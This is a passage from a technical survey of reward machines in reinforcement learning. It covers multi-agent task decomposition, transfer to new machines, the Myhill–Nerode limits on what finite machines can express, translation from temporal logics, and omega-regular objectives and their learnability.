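In their example, agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red barrier. Agent 2 is stuck behind a yellow barrier and agent 3 behind a green one. Each barrier opens with a button of the same colour. Agent 1 presses the yellow button so that agent 2 can reach the green one. Agent 2 presses that, and agent 3 can then join agent 2 at the red button, which works only if two agents stand on it together. The team machine has eight states.

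Each agent gets a list of the events that concern it, which for agent 1 are the yellow button, the red button and the goal. Neary and colleagues then remove every transition for an event outside the list and merge the two states it connected. They keep merging states until no remaining event leads from one state to two different states. For agent 1, the five states of the team machine that describe how agents 2 and 3 get to the red button become a single waiting state. Agent 1's machine has four states: press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal, and done.

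The split can lose information. Suppose one agent must bring coffee before another may bring mail. If the first agent's list contains only coffee and the second's only mail, their two machines allow the mail to come first. Adding coffee to the second agent's list restores the order. Neary and colleagues give a general test, which combines the small machines into one and checks that it matches the team machine transition for transition. The combined machine allows every interleaving of the small machines' events, except that a shared event happens at once in every machine that lists it. An existing algorithm can do the check automatically. If the machines match, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when it completes every agent's part. If they don't, the designer can extend the lists and test again.

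Each agent can then train alone. When it reaches a point where it would need a teammate, such as standing on the red button, the simulation signals with probability 0.3 that the teammate has done its part. In the real team, the agents communicate to confirm shared events. Training alone avoids a standard difficulty of team learning, where each agent's best behaviour keeps changing while its teammates are still learning. However, the method assumes that agents' movements don't affect one another, and it trains each agent with idealised teammates who always do their part eventually.

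If the reward is 1 for finishing and there is no discounting, the agents' separate success rates give upper and lower bounds on the team's. Suppose each agent finishes its part with probability 0.95 when the team acts together. A team of three then succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. For a team of ten, the lower bound is 10 × 0.95 − 9 = 0.5, so the same individual success rate guarantees less as the team grows.

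Neary and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid. In one task, agents had to meet and then go to separate goals. With two agents, a single learner controlling both needed more than ten times as much training as the new method. With three agents, it would have had to store about two billion values, so the researchers did not run it. Independent learners with hand-made options did slightly better than the new method with two agents, but with ten they failed to learn the meeting task in the time allowed, while the new method learned it quickly. On the buttons task, the new method's policy finished 20 steps sooner than the independent learners' policy, probably because the hand-made options excluded the best routes.

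*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) argues that such methods work only if the agents depend weakly on each other, because each agent's machine has to stay small. It instead specifies the team's task as a hierarchy of reward machines. A policy for a high-level event chooses which lower-level subtasks to carry out, and the policies at the bottom choose the actions of all the agents.

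### Carrying learned parts over to a new machine

By 2022, policies that generalise to unseen tasks existed for LTL formulas but not for reward machines. Vaezipoor and colleagues had trained policies on randomly generated formulas and found that these policies could follow new formulas. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) continues that line of work.

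In *Skill Machines* (2022), the agent first learns a set of basic skills, each with its own Q-function, that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" without further training. Given a new reward machine, the method assigns a combination of skills to each machine state, and the agent follows it while the machine is in that state. The paper proves that some assignment is optimal for the given machine, so the agent doesn't have to relearn how to move. The proof shows only that such an assignment exists; finding it is a separate problem. Li and colleagues add that this kind of composition needs a small, known list of goal states that covers all the tasks. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) is also meant for new tasks, and plans on the machine itself.

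*ARM-FM* (2025) gives every machine state a description, such as "pick up a blue key", which a model converts into a list of numbers. Similar descriptions give similar lists. A single policy receives this list along with what the agent observes, so when a new machine contains a state whose description resembles one from training, the policy can behave as it did in the earlier state. In the paper's comparison, the agent solved new combinations of familiar subgoals without further training only if it had both the descriptions and the machine's rewards. The result holds within one domain, and for a subgoal unlike any in training, the policy would have no similar description to rely on.

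Li and colleagues transfer knowledge about events and let the agent learn a fresh policy for each new machine. The agent starts with a fixed set of recorded runs in which every state is labelled with the events that are true there. From these it learns to recognise the events, along with a small set of value functions that it can combine to estimate the optimal values for any machine over those events. This estimate serves as the potential for reward shaping. It can change between environment states while the machine state stays the same, so the agent also gets a signal between events.

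With these parts, the agent computes its own rewards for a new machine and trains on them without anyone telling it whether it succeeded. In a gridworld seen through images and a simulated robotics task, it learned behaviours that appear nowhere in the recorded runs, while methods that learned from whole task descriptions failed. But if the agent misrecognises an event, the reward it computes will also be wrong, and further training on the new machine cannot reveal the mistake.

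## Which tasks a finite machine can express

The learning methods so far all assume that the task can be written as a reward machine. Some tasks cannot be, because they need more memory than any fixed number of states provides. A theorem from automata theory determines exactly which tasks can be written as reward machines and gives the size of the smallest machine for each. John Myhill and Anil Nerode first proved it in 1957, for automata that accept or reject. Van Heerdt (2014), in *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines*, wrote out the proof for machines with outputs, which include simple reward machines.

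### Histories that a machine can treat alike

Let R be a rule that gives a number R(h) for every non-empty sequence h of event sets. This number is the reward for the last step of h. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

R(hv) = R(h′v) for every non-empty continuation v,

where hv stands for h followed by v. Equivalent histories may have earned different rewards so far, but from now on the same events earn the same rewards after either of them. This sorts all histories into classes.

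The theorem states that a simple reward machine can produce R if and only if the number of classes is finite. In that case the smallest machine has exactly one state per class.

Histories in the coffee errand with decorations fall into three classes: no coffee yet, has coffee, and finished. Reaching the office next earns 1 after a "has coffee" history and 0 after any other, which separates that class from the other two. Getting coffee and then reaching the office earns 1 if the agent had no coffee yet and 0 if it had finished, which separates those two. A delivery and a broken decoration both count as finished because the agent earns nothing after either. The smallest machine therefore has three states, one fewer than the machine in the 2018 paper.

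### The proof

Suppose first that a machine with k states produces R.

1. Take two histories that leave the machine in the same state.
2. From there on, its moves and outputs depend only on that state and the events that follow, so every continuation earns the same rewards after either history.
3. The two histories are therefore equivalent.

All histories that lead to the same state therefore belong to the same class, so there are at most k classes. Any machine for R thus needs at least as many states as there are classes.

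If the number of classes is finite, we can build a machine with one state for each class, where [h] is the class of the history h. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. When it is in [h] and reads the event set a, it moves to [ha] and outputs R(ha).

This definition works only if the next state and the output do not depend on which history represents the class. Let h and h′ be equivalent. If v is a continuation of ha, then av is a continuation of h, so ha and h′a are equivalent and the next state is the same. Because a is a non-empty continuation, R(ha) = R(h′a), so the output is the same. By induction, the machine is in [h] after reading h, and it gives the correct reward for whatever comes next.

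The new machine has one state per class, the smallest number possible. Van Heerdt also proves that it is the only machine of that size, apart from the names of the states.

The number of classes depends on considering only non-empty continuations. If the empty continuation were allowed, equivalent histories would also have to agree on the reward just received. The patrol would then have a fifth class, "has just completed a lap", which is the extra state its machine needs when rewards are attached to states instead of edges.

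### What "smallest" leaves out

The theorem counts classes over all event sequences, including those that never occur in a given building. In the running example, the robot cannot reach F without passing the other letters in the chain, so a machine with one non-terminal state that gives the reward at F and ends the run produces the same rewards as the six-state machine. The six-state machine is still better for learning, because HRM turns each of its edges into an option.

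Equal rewards are also a stricter requirement than equal behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) treats two machines as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policy, and defines the minimal machine as the equivalent one with the fewest states. Suppose a patrol earns a reward of 1 for the first lap and 2 for every later one. Its rewards have eight classes, four for the first lap and four for the rest. If every letter marks a single cell and every move succeeds, the best plan is the shortest route from letter to letter, as it is when every lap earns 1, so four states are enough to give the same optimal policy.

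### Regular expressions over histories

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of regular expressions. They state that a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches. Each letter in these expressions is a whole transition (s, a, s′).

The two descriptions are equivalent. A designer can translate each expression into an automaton and run all the automata side by side, with the list of their current states as a finite memory. Conversely, the histories that lead to any one state of a machine form a regular language, because making that state the only accepting one turns the machine into an automaton for those histories. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) lists loops, conditions and interleaving as typical dependencies of this kind. The patrol is a loop, and collecting coffee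 and mail in either order is an interleaving.

A reward machine can also be converted into an ordinary automaton without losing its rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs an automaton that reads pairs of an event set and a reward. The automaton follows the machine's transitions while each reward matches the machine's output, and otherwise moves to a single extra trap state. It accepts exactly the sequences of pairs that the machine can produce.

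This makes it possible to check whether two machines always give the same rewards. When a machine with m states and one with n states run side by side on the same sequence, there are at most m · n pairs of states. A sequence that visits more pairs than that must repeat one, and cutting out the steps between the two visits gives a shorter sequence with the same ending. So if the machines ever disagree, they disagree within the first m · n steps of some sequence. For the four-state and eight-state patrols above, that is 32 steps.

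### Counting to a limit and collecting in any order

Suppose the agent earns 1 for its K-th coffee and nothing for any other. A machine with K + 1 states suffices, with one state for each number of coffees from 0 to K − 1 and one for "K or more". No smaller machine works. If i < j < K, an agent that gets K − j more coffees earns the reward if it already had j coffees, but not if it had i.

A reward machine for collecting n items in any order and then going to the office can be built with 2ⁿ states before the delivery, and by the theorem no fewer will do. Take two different sets of collected items, and let S be one that contains an item missing from the other. Suppose the agent then collects everything missing from S and goes to the office. This completes the task if the agent had already collected S, but not if it had collected the other set, because an item from S is still missing. Each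 set is therefore its own class and needs its own state.

The number of states depends heavily on how much of the items' order is fixed. Ten items in a fixed order need only eleven states before the delivery. Two independent lists of five, each in a fixed order, need 6 · 6 = 36, because the agent may have finished anywhere from none to all five items on each list. Ten items in any order need 1,024.

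*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on multi-agent collaboration, combines the two counts. A history is successful if the team meets k obligations without exceeding a budget of B. The smallest automaton for this has (B + 1) · 2ᵏ + 2 states: one for each combination of remaining budget and open obligations, one for success and one for failure. A budget of 5 and ten obligations give 6,146 states. A reward machine that gives a single reward for success needs one fewer, because no reward follows either success or failure, so one state can represent both.

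### Equal numbers of coffees and mails

Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it reaches the office having picked up exactly as many coffees as mails. No finite machine can produce this reward.

Suppose a machine with N states could express this task. Consider the N + 1 histories that contain 0, 1, 2, …, N coffees and nothing else. At least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, say the ones with i and j coffees, where i < j. Suppose the agent then picks up i mails and goes to the office. It should earn 1 if it had i coffees and 0 if it had j. But the machine gives the same reward in both cases, because it started from the same state and read the same events, so one of the rewards is wrong. In terms of the theorem, each difference between the two counts is a separate class, so there are infinitely many classes.

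A finite machine can express this task if episodes have a limited length. Suppose every episode ends after 100 steps and each step brings at most one item. The machine then needs to track the difference between coffees and mails only while the agent can still even it out. An agent that is 49 coffees ahead has used at least 49 steps and needs 49 more for the mails and one for the office, 99 in total. At 50 ahead, the total is 101, which exceeds the limit. So 99 states for the differences from −49 to 49, plus one for "too far apart", are enough. No smaller machine works, because for any two of these 100 states, some continuation within the limit leads to different rewards. With an episode limit of 1,000 steps, the smallest machine has 1,000 states.

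If episodes have a maximum length, a reward machine can express any reward that depends on events, because there are only finitely many event sequences and the machine can have a state for each. This guarantee is of little use without a bound on the machine's size. With three possible letters per step and episodes of 100 steps, a machine that stores the whole history has more than 10⁴⁷ states. Checking for equal numbers of coffees and mails takes only a hundred states, because the reward depends on very little of the history.

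### Why "machines cannot count" is misleading

Toro Icarte and colleagues give "counting how many times a state has been reached" as an example of something no reward machine can express. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, likewise describe counting as beyond machines limited to regular languages. Both statements are correct for counts without an upper limit, but they could be misread as ruling out all counting. The table lists several rewards for picking up coffee.

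| Reward | Smallest machine |
|---|---|
| 1 for every coffee | 1 state |
| 1 for every third coffee | 3 states |
| 1 for the third coffee only | 4 states |
| k for the k-th coffee | none |
| 0.5ᵏ⁻¹ for the k-th coffee | none |

The rewards in the last two rows take infinitely many values, but a finite machine has only finitely many outputs, at most one for each combination of a state and a set of events.

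A reward machine needs to count events only when the size of a later reward depends on how many have occurred. The one-state machine in the first row does not count coffees, but its undiscounted return equals the number of coffees because the return sums the rewards. The endless patrol machine likewise gives a reward for every lap without counting laps. In an undiscounted run of 1,000 steps, an agent that completes a lap every 20 steps has a return of 50, although the machine records only which letter comes next.

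Even then a finite machine can come close. When the reward halves with every coffee, a machine with 11 states can give the correct reward for the first ten coffees and nothing after that. The rewards it leaves out add up to less than 0.002.

Discounting has the same effect on coffees and mails when episodes have no length limit. The hundred-state machine above gives the right reward for the first 100 steps. After that it may be wrong by up to 1 at every step, but with γ = 0.9 these errors change the return by at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ / 0.1, or about 0.0003, so every policy has almost the same return under the machine as under the exact rule. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes nearly 1,300 steps and about as many states. The exact limit matters most in practice when the discount factor is close to 1 or the approximating machine is too big to learn with.

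*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places reward machines at the lowest level of Chomsky's hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory needed to recognize them. Machines with counters or a stack, covered in a later section, belong to higher levels.

### Translating formulas into machines

Designers can describe the same kinds of task in temporal logics or regular expressions, often more briefly than by drawing a machine by hand. Before 2019, exploiting the structure of these descriptions during learning required a separate algorithm for each language. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues proposed reward machines as a common form. A program translates a description from the designer's preferred language into a machine, and the same learning algorithms then work for every language.

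Their list of suitable languages includes LTLf, the past-time logic that Bacchus and colleagues used in 1996, LDLf, regular expressions, and the safe and co-safe formulas of LTL. It also includes parts of TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, and of Golog, a programming language for agents. The input is a list of formulas paired with rewards, as in the 1996 work, and the formulas can be in different languages.

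The translation follows Brafman and colleagues in building one automaton per formula and running them all in parallel. Each state of the machine combines one state from every automaton. If the automata for n formulas have m₁, m₂, …, mₙ states, the machine has at most m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ states and at most 2ⁿ outputs, one for each subset of formulas that can be true together.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches the office with an even number of coffees so far, and −5 when it breaks its first decoration. The automaton for the office rule has three states: an odd number of coffees, an even number with the agent at the office, and an even number with the agent elsewhere. The automaton for the decoration rule also has three: nothing broken, first decoration broken at this step, and first decoration broken earlier. The product of the two automata has nine states, but one never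 occurs because no cell contains both an office and a decoration, which leaves eight.

The smallest machine has only four states, which record whether the number of coffees is odd or even and whether a decoration has broken. The automata need extra states to record what happened at the current step because they can accept only by being in a certain state, while a simple reward machine attaches the reward to a transition. A designer who wants a small machine should therefore merge equivalent states after the translation.

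In other cases the bound is exact. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step for each of ten locations it has already visited. The formula for each location, "once at location i", has a two-state automaton. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of these states are separate classes, so the designer's ten short formulas give the learner a machine with 1,024 states.

### Why one formula can need a huge machine

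For LTLf, the number of automaton states can grow as a double exponential in the length of the formula, roughly 2 to the power 2ˡ for length l. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, whose states are combinations of subformulas that still have to come true. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same letter, and it accepts if some series of choices leads to an accepting state. The second exponential comes from making the automaton deterministic. The deterministic version has to track the set of all states that the nondeterministic one might be in, and N states have 2ᴺ subsets.

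This growth is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a courier reads order numbers of ten binary digits, one digit per step, until a signal announces the last number. It earns a reward of 1 if the last number repeats an earlier one. An LTLf formula can express this in a few hundred symbols, because it only has to require that some earlier number match the last one in each of the ten digits. But until the signal comes, the last number could be any of the 1,024 possible numbers, so the machine needs a separate state for each set of numbers that may have appeared. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such sets, or more than 10³⁰⁸.

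Camacho and colleagues say that the available translation tools nevertheless work well in practice. They also gave the double exponential as the worst case for past-time formulas, but *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) later showed that a single exponential is enough if the designer writes the formula in the past tense from the start.

A finite machine can evaluate a past-time formula one step at a time. "Once φ" is true now if φ is true now or "once φ" was true a step ago. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true a step ago. So the machine needs one bit for each subformula, and m subformulas give about 2ᵐ states. A formula that asks whether the agent got coffee exactly ten steps ago has eleven subformulas, and its automaton needs 2¹¹ = 2,048 states because it must store whether the agent got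 coffee at the present step and at each of the ten before it.

Translating a past-time formula into a machine takes less computation, but the task still needs as many states. The machine for the order numbers has at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states however the designer describes the task, so a past-time formula for it must have at least about a thousand subformulas. De Giacomo et al. note that converting formulas between the two tenses takes a lot of computation.

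### An even number of coffees

All these languages can be translated into reward machines, but they do not all cover the same tasks. A reward for reaching the office with an even number of coffees takes a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that swap at every coffee. A regular expression for the runs with an even number of coffees is

`n* (c n* c n*)*`

where c is a step with coffee and n a step without. LDLf can contain this expression directly. No LTLf formula can describe the same runs.

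To see why, take runs in which every step is a coffee. All steps of such a run look alike, except for the number of steps that remain. Call the depth of a formula the number of temporal operators nested inside one another. A formula of depth d has the same truth value at every step from which more than d steps remain, counting the step itself:

- At depth 0 the formula only mentions present events, which are the same at every step.
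- "Next φ" looks one step ahead, so its value settles one step further from the end than the value of φ.
- "φ until ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next step. Far enough from the end, φ and ψ no longer change. If ψ is true there, so is the whole formula, and if both are false, so is the whole formula. If only φ is true, the formula has the same value as one step later.

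"Eventually" and "always" are defined using "until", so these cases cover every formula. A formula of depth 5 therefore has the same value on a run of seven coffees as on a run of eight, while "an even number of coffees" is false for seven and true for eight. The same argument works for every depth.

LTLf can express a task only if the task's smallest automaton meets one condition. When the agent repeats any fixed sequence of events often enough, one more repetition must no longer change the state. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) contains the theorem behind this test, which equates the languages that LTL formulas define with those that a finite "aperiodic" algebraic structure recognises. The coffee task fails the test because it swaps "even" and "odd" forever. The patrol, one of the four standard office tasks, also fails, because an agent that walks it backwards puts the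 automaton in a cycle that repeats every three laps.

*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) relates these languages to classical logic. LTLf is exactly as expressive as first-order logic over the steps of a finite run, which can be used to state that some step has a certain property. LDLf and regular expressions are as expressive as monadic second-order logic, which can also be used to state that some set of steps has a certain property. Expressing parity requires such a set, one that contains the first coffee and every second one after it, but not the last.

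| Languages | Matching logic | A task within reach | A task out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf, past-time LTL | first-order | coffee, then the office | an even number of coffees |
| LDLf, regular expressions, finite automata, simple reward machines | monadic second-order | an even number of coffees | equal numbers of coffees and mails |

Regular expressions have the full power of automata but are awkward to write, because they lack direct ways to express "not" and "and". LDLf adds both. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, replaced the regular expressions inside the formulas with nondeterministic automata. Their logic is also as expressive as monadic second-order logic, and a program can decide with polynomial memory whether any run satisfies a given formula. A designer can use this check to find tasks that no agent could complete.

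*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL in expressiveness. That comparison concerns conditions on runs that never end, which the next section covers. On finite runs, reward machines can express strictly more than LTLf.

### The choice of events

A simple reward machine reads only events, so what it can express depends on which events the designer has chosen. Suppose there is no event for getting coffee. An agent that gets coffee and reaches the office on its fourth step produces the events none, none, none, office. An agent that reaches the office on its fourth step without coffee produces the same events. Every simple machine therefore gives both agents the same rewards, however many states it has.

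*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) formalizes this problem with an agent whose labelling function differs from the correct one. A machine may encode the reward under the correct labels even though no machine encodes it under the labels the agent observes. Li and colleagues compare an agent without a labelling function to an employee whose boss gives instructions with made-up nouns. The employee knows the order of the steps but not what to pick up.

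Missing events limit a general reward machine less, because its outputs are functions of the whole transition. It can reward the agent for reaching a certain cell even if that cell has no event. Its memory still depends on the events, so without an event for coffee it cannot record that the agent has been to the coffee machine.

Adding events can also let a finite machine express a task it otherwise could not. If the labelling function supplies an event for "as many coffees as mails so far", a one-state machine can give a reward at the office when the numbers are equal. But a labelling function depends only on the current transition, so the environment state has to contain the difference between the two counts, for instance on a tally board in the office. If the environment has finitely many states, the board can show only finitely many differences, so the task can still be expressed only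 up to a bound. A finite machine can express the whole task if the environment has infinitely many states and the board can show any difference.

Noise is a separate obstacle because the theorem assumes that the same events always earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that ordinary machines can therefore encode only deterministic rewards. In its example, a miner earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for platinum. If the payments fluctuate around these values, no ordinary machine can reproduce them. A designer who only wants the right expected return can use the average payment instead, as long as that average depends only on the machine state and the events.

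## Tasks that are judged over an infinite run

The patrol machine gives a reward for every lap, but it cannot require that the laps never stop. In temporal logic that requirement is G F lap. As with G F office, no finite part of a run can confirm or refute it. The same is true of the dual form F G B, "eventually always B", which could require a robot to go to its charging room at some point and never leave again. Even after a thousand steps in the room the robot can still leave, and after leaving it can still return for good.

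### Automata without a last letter

An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects a word after its last letter, but an infinite run has no last letter. A Büchi automaton, named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, has the same kind of states and transitions, but the designer marks some transitions as accepting. The automaton accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The patrol machine becomes an automaton for "patrol forever" if its last edge, from u₃ back to u₀, is the accepting one.

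No deterministic Büchi automaton can express F G B. Suppose one did.

1. On a run that stays in B forever, it must take an accepting transition after finitely many steps.
2. At that point, let the run leave B for one step and then return. If it stayed in B from then on, it would satisfy the formula, so the automaton must take another accepting transition after finitely many more steps.
3. Repeating this forever produces a run that leaves B infinitely often and still takes infinitely many accepting transitions. The automaton wrongly accepts it.

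A Büchi automaton that can guess is able to accept exactly the runs that eventually stay in B forever. It waits in a first part and may jump at any step to a second part, where each step in B is accepting and a step outside B leads to a trap. It accepts a run if some choice of when to jump succeeds. In the product MDP, the agent chooses when to jump by taking an extra action, which amounts to declaring that it will stay in B from then on. An automaton is limit-deterministic if all its guesses come before its first accepting transition. Every Büchi automaton can be converted to a limit-deterministic one that accepts the same runs and whose guesses the agent can make without knowing the future.

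A set of infinite runs is ω-regular (omega-regular) if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs in it. Every LTL formula defines such a set. Deterministic automata can also accept every ω-regular set if they use a more complicated acceptance rule, due to Michael Rabin. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often.

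### A larger return for a worse policy

Under an ω-regular objective, the value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the condition. It doesn't depend on how frequently the accepting transitions occur. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that takes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, takes one at every step and otherwise never takes one. The first is better under the objective because it satisfies the condition with probability 1. But if every accepting transition gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the first has an expected return of 0.59 and the second of 5. The second still has the higher return when γ is closer to 1, because its average reward per step is 0.5 and the first's is 0.1.

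Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, moved this problem to the office patrol. An electrical wire hangs across the corridor between A and B. The robot can try to fix it, which breaks the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise clears the corridor for good. It can also avoid the wire by going from A to B by way of D and C and then retracing its steps. Suppose neighbouring letters are five steps apart, the robot starts at D, and each lap gives a reward of 1:

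| | Avoid the wire | Fix the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per lap | 30 | 20 |
| Probability of patrolling forever | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected return, γ = 0.99 | 2.87 | 3.63 |
| Average reward per step | 0.033 | 0.040 |

The patrol machine therefore favours the policy under which one robot in five breaks down. A penalty for breaking down fixes this case if it exceeds about 4. If the probability of a breakdown is 1/100, the penalty has to exceed about 170, because a given penalty lowers the expected reward less when breakdowns are rarer. No single penalty works for every probability, and the learner doesn't know the probability in advance.

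Rewards taken from a Rabin automaton can fail in another way. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewarding good transitions and penalising bad ones, for one pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues give a counterexample with four cells in a square. The agent starts in the top left, and the action "go" takes it to the top right or the bottom left, with probability 1/2 each in the simplest case. The task is to settle in either of those two cells and never enter the bottom right. The agent always succeeds if it goes once and then rests. But each of the two cells belongs to its own pair, so each reward function rewards resting in only one of them. An agent that maximises either reward leaves the other cell whenever it lands there, with an even chance of entering the forbidden cell, and so succeeds only 2/3 of the time overall.

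### A coin toss at every accepting transition

The 2018 paper, published at a conference in 2019, replaced the condition on infinite runs with the goal of reaching a particular state. It adds a new state t, which the agent can never leave, to the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic automaton. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and continues as usual with probability ζ, where 0 < ζ < 1. The agent then learns to maximise its probability of reaching t.

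A run with k accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. In the office, whatever the value of ζ, the safe patrol reaches t with probability 1 and the risky patrol with probability 0.8. The agent therefore learns to avoid the wire.

Runs with only a few accepting transitions can lead the agent to prefer the wrong policy. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes no accepting transitions, while another always takes ten accepting transitions and then no more. With ζ = 0.7, the second policy reaches t with probability 0.97, so the agent prefers it. With ζ = 0.9, that probability drops to 0.65, and the agent prefers the first policy.

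Hahn and colleagues prove that every environment has a threshold below 1 such that, if ζ is above it, any policy that is optimal for reaching t is also optimal for the original condition. A policy's probability of reaching t exceeds its probability of success by at most (1 − ζ) · f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the region it never leaves. The product has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a positive gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than that gap for every policy, a policy that is worse than the best one is also less likely to reach t.

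If some policy succeeds with certainty, every ζ is correct in theory, because a run with finitely many accepting transitions always has some chance of missing t. But that chance can be numerically negligible. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, it is about one in a million. In an experiment with 41 states, the agent chose between two chains. One had many accepting transitions but ended badly, and the other had none but ended well. After 20,000 episodes of Q-learning with a small ζ, the agent rated the two as equally good and succeeded half the time. Its estimate for the bad chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

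A large ζ makes learning slow. With ζ = 0.99, the agent needs 100 accepting transitions on average before it reaches t, which on the safe patrol is 3,000 steps. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, addressed this delay with a variant equivalent to a discounted sum whose discount is biased. To see how such a sum can replace the coin toss, suppose each accepting transition pays 1 − ζ and multiplies all later rewards by ζ, while other steps are not discounted at all. Then k accepting transitions earn

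(1 − ζ) · (1 + ζ + … + ζᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᵏ,

exactly the probability of reaching t, but the first payment arrives with the first lap.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes such methods as correct only in a limit that their parameters cannot reach. This is compatible with the 2018 theorem, because each environment has its own threshold below 1 but no single ζ is above all of these thresholds.

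### Translations that do not know the probabilities

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether another translation could avoid this dependence. The translation receives the environment's states, actions, start state and labels, but not its transition probabilities. It must produce rewards whose optimal policies are optimal for the task, whatever those probabilities are.

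With discounted rewards, this is impossible even for "eventually reach the goal". In the proof, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step, so for any q above 0 it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ = 0.99, p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the first action has an expected return of 0.9 and the second only 0.09.

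The general argument covers every reward machine:

1. If p = 1 and q = 0, waiting never succeeds, so the machine must give a higher return for going straight to the goal than for waiting forever. Let ε be the difference.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than ε/2.
3. If q is small enough, the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t, so its return stays close to that of waiting forever. With p slightly below 1, the first action then has the higher return, although only waiting reaches the goal with certainty.

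The number of machine states plays no part in this, so history-dependent rewards with unlimited memory fail too.

Long-run average rewards work better. A two-state machine that gives 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards has an expected average reward equal to the probability of reaching the goal. Swapping 0 and 1 gives the probability of never reaching it. But Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only events works for G F b (b occurs infinitely often) in every environment. A finite machine can track the time since the last b only up to some limit. A run in which b occurs infinitely often, but rarely enough, therefore earns barely more on average than some run in which b stops. The machine must give clearly more reward when b occurs at every step, so a policy that yields b at every step with probability 0.9 and never otherwise earns more than one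 that is certain to yield b infinitely often, but rarely.

Earlier work left open whether a machine built for one environment's states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) showed that it can. The paper first shows that Markov rewards are not enough, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under Markov rewards, a car that visits once gets the same average reward as a car that never visits. A machine with three states (no visit, one visit, more than one) solves the problem because it gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

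Their general machine follows the Rabin automaton and updates its memory from the whole transition, not only from the events. For each state in a region, it fixes one action, chosen so that an agent that follows these actions keeps meeting the condition. Only runs that eventually commit to such a plan earn an average reward of 1. If the machine instead gave a reward of 1 per step wherever the agent could satisfy the condition, then in "visit the office infinitely often" it would reward standing still next door. Building the basic version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. An extended version drops this requirement.

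### What finitely many steps can guarantee

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, after N steps, its policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an efficient PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "No broken decoration in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "never break a decoration" and "eventually reach the office" are not.

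Two environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the second environment the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Until it has left g at least once, it cannot tell which environment it is in, and any choice is a guess. The number of steps must be at least

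N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 steps if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p = 0.000001, so no N the algorithm chooses is large enough for every p.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because such rare successes add almost nothing to the return. With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, the right action has a return of about 0.01 and the wrong one 0, so an agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of optimal can choose either. Under an LTL objective, the right action succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, however small p is.

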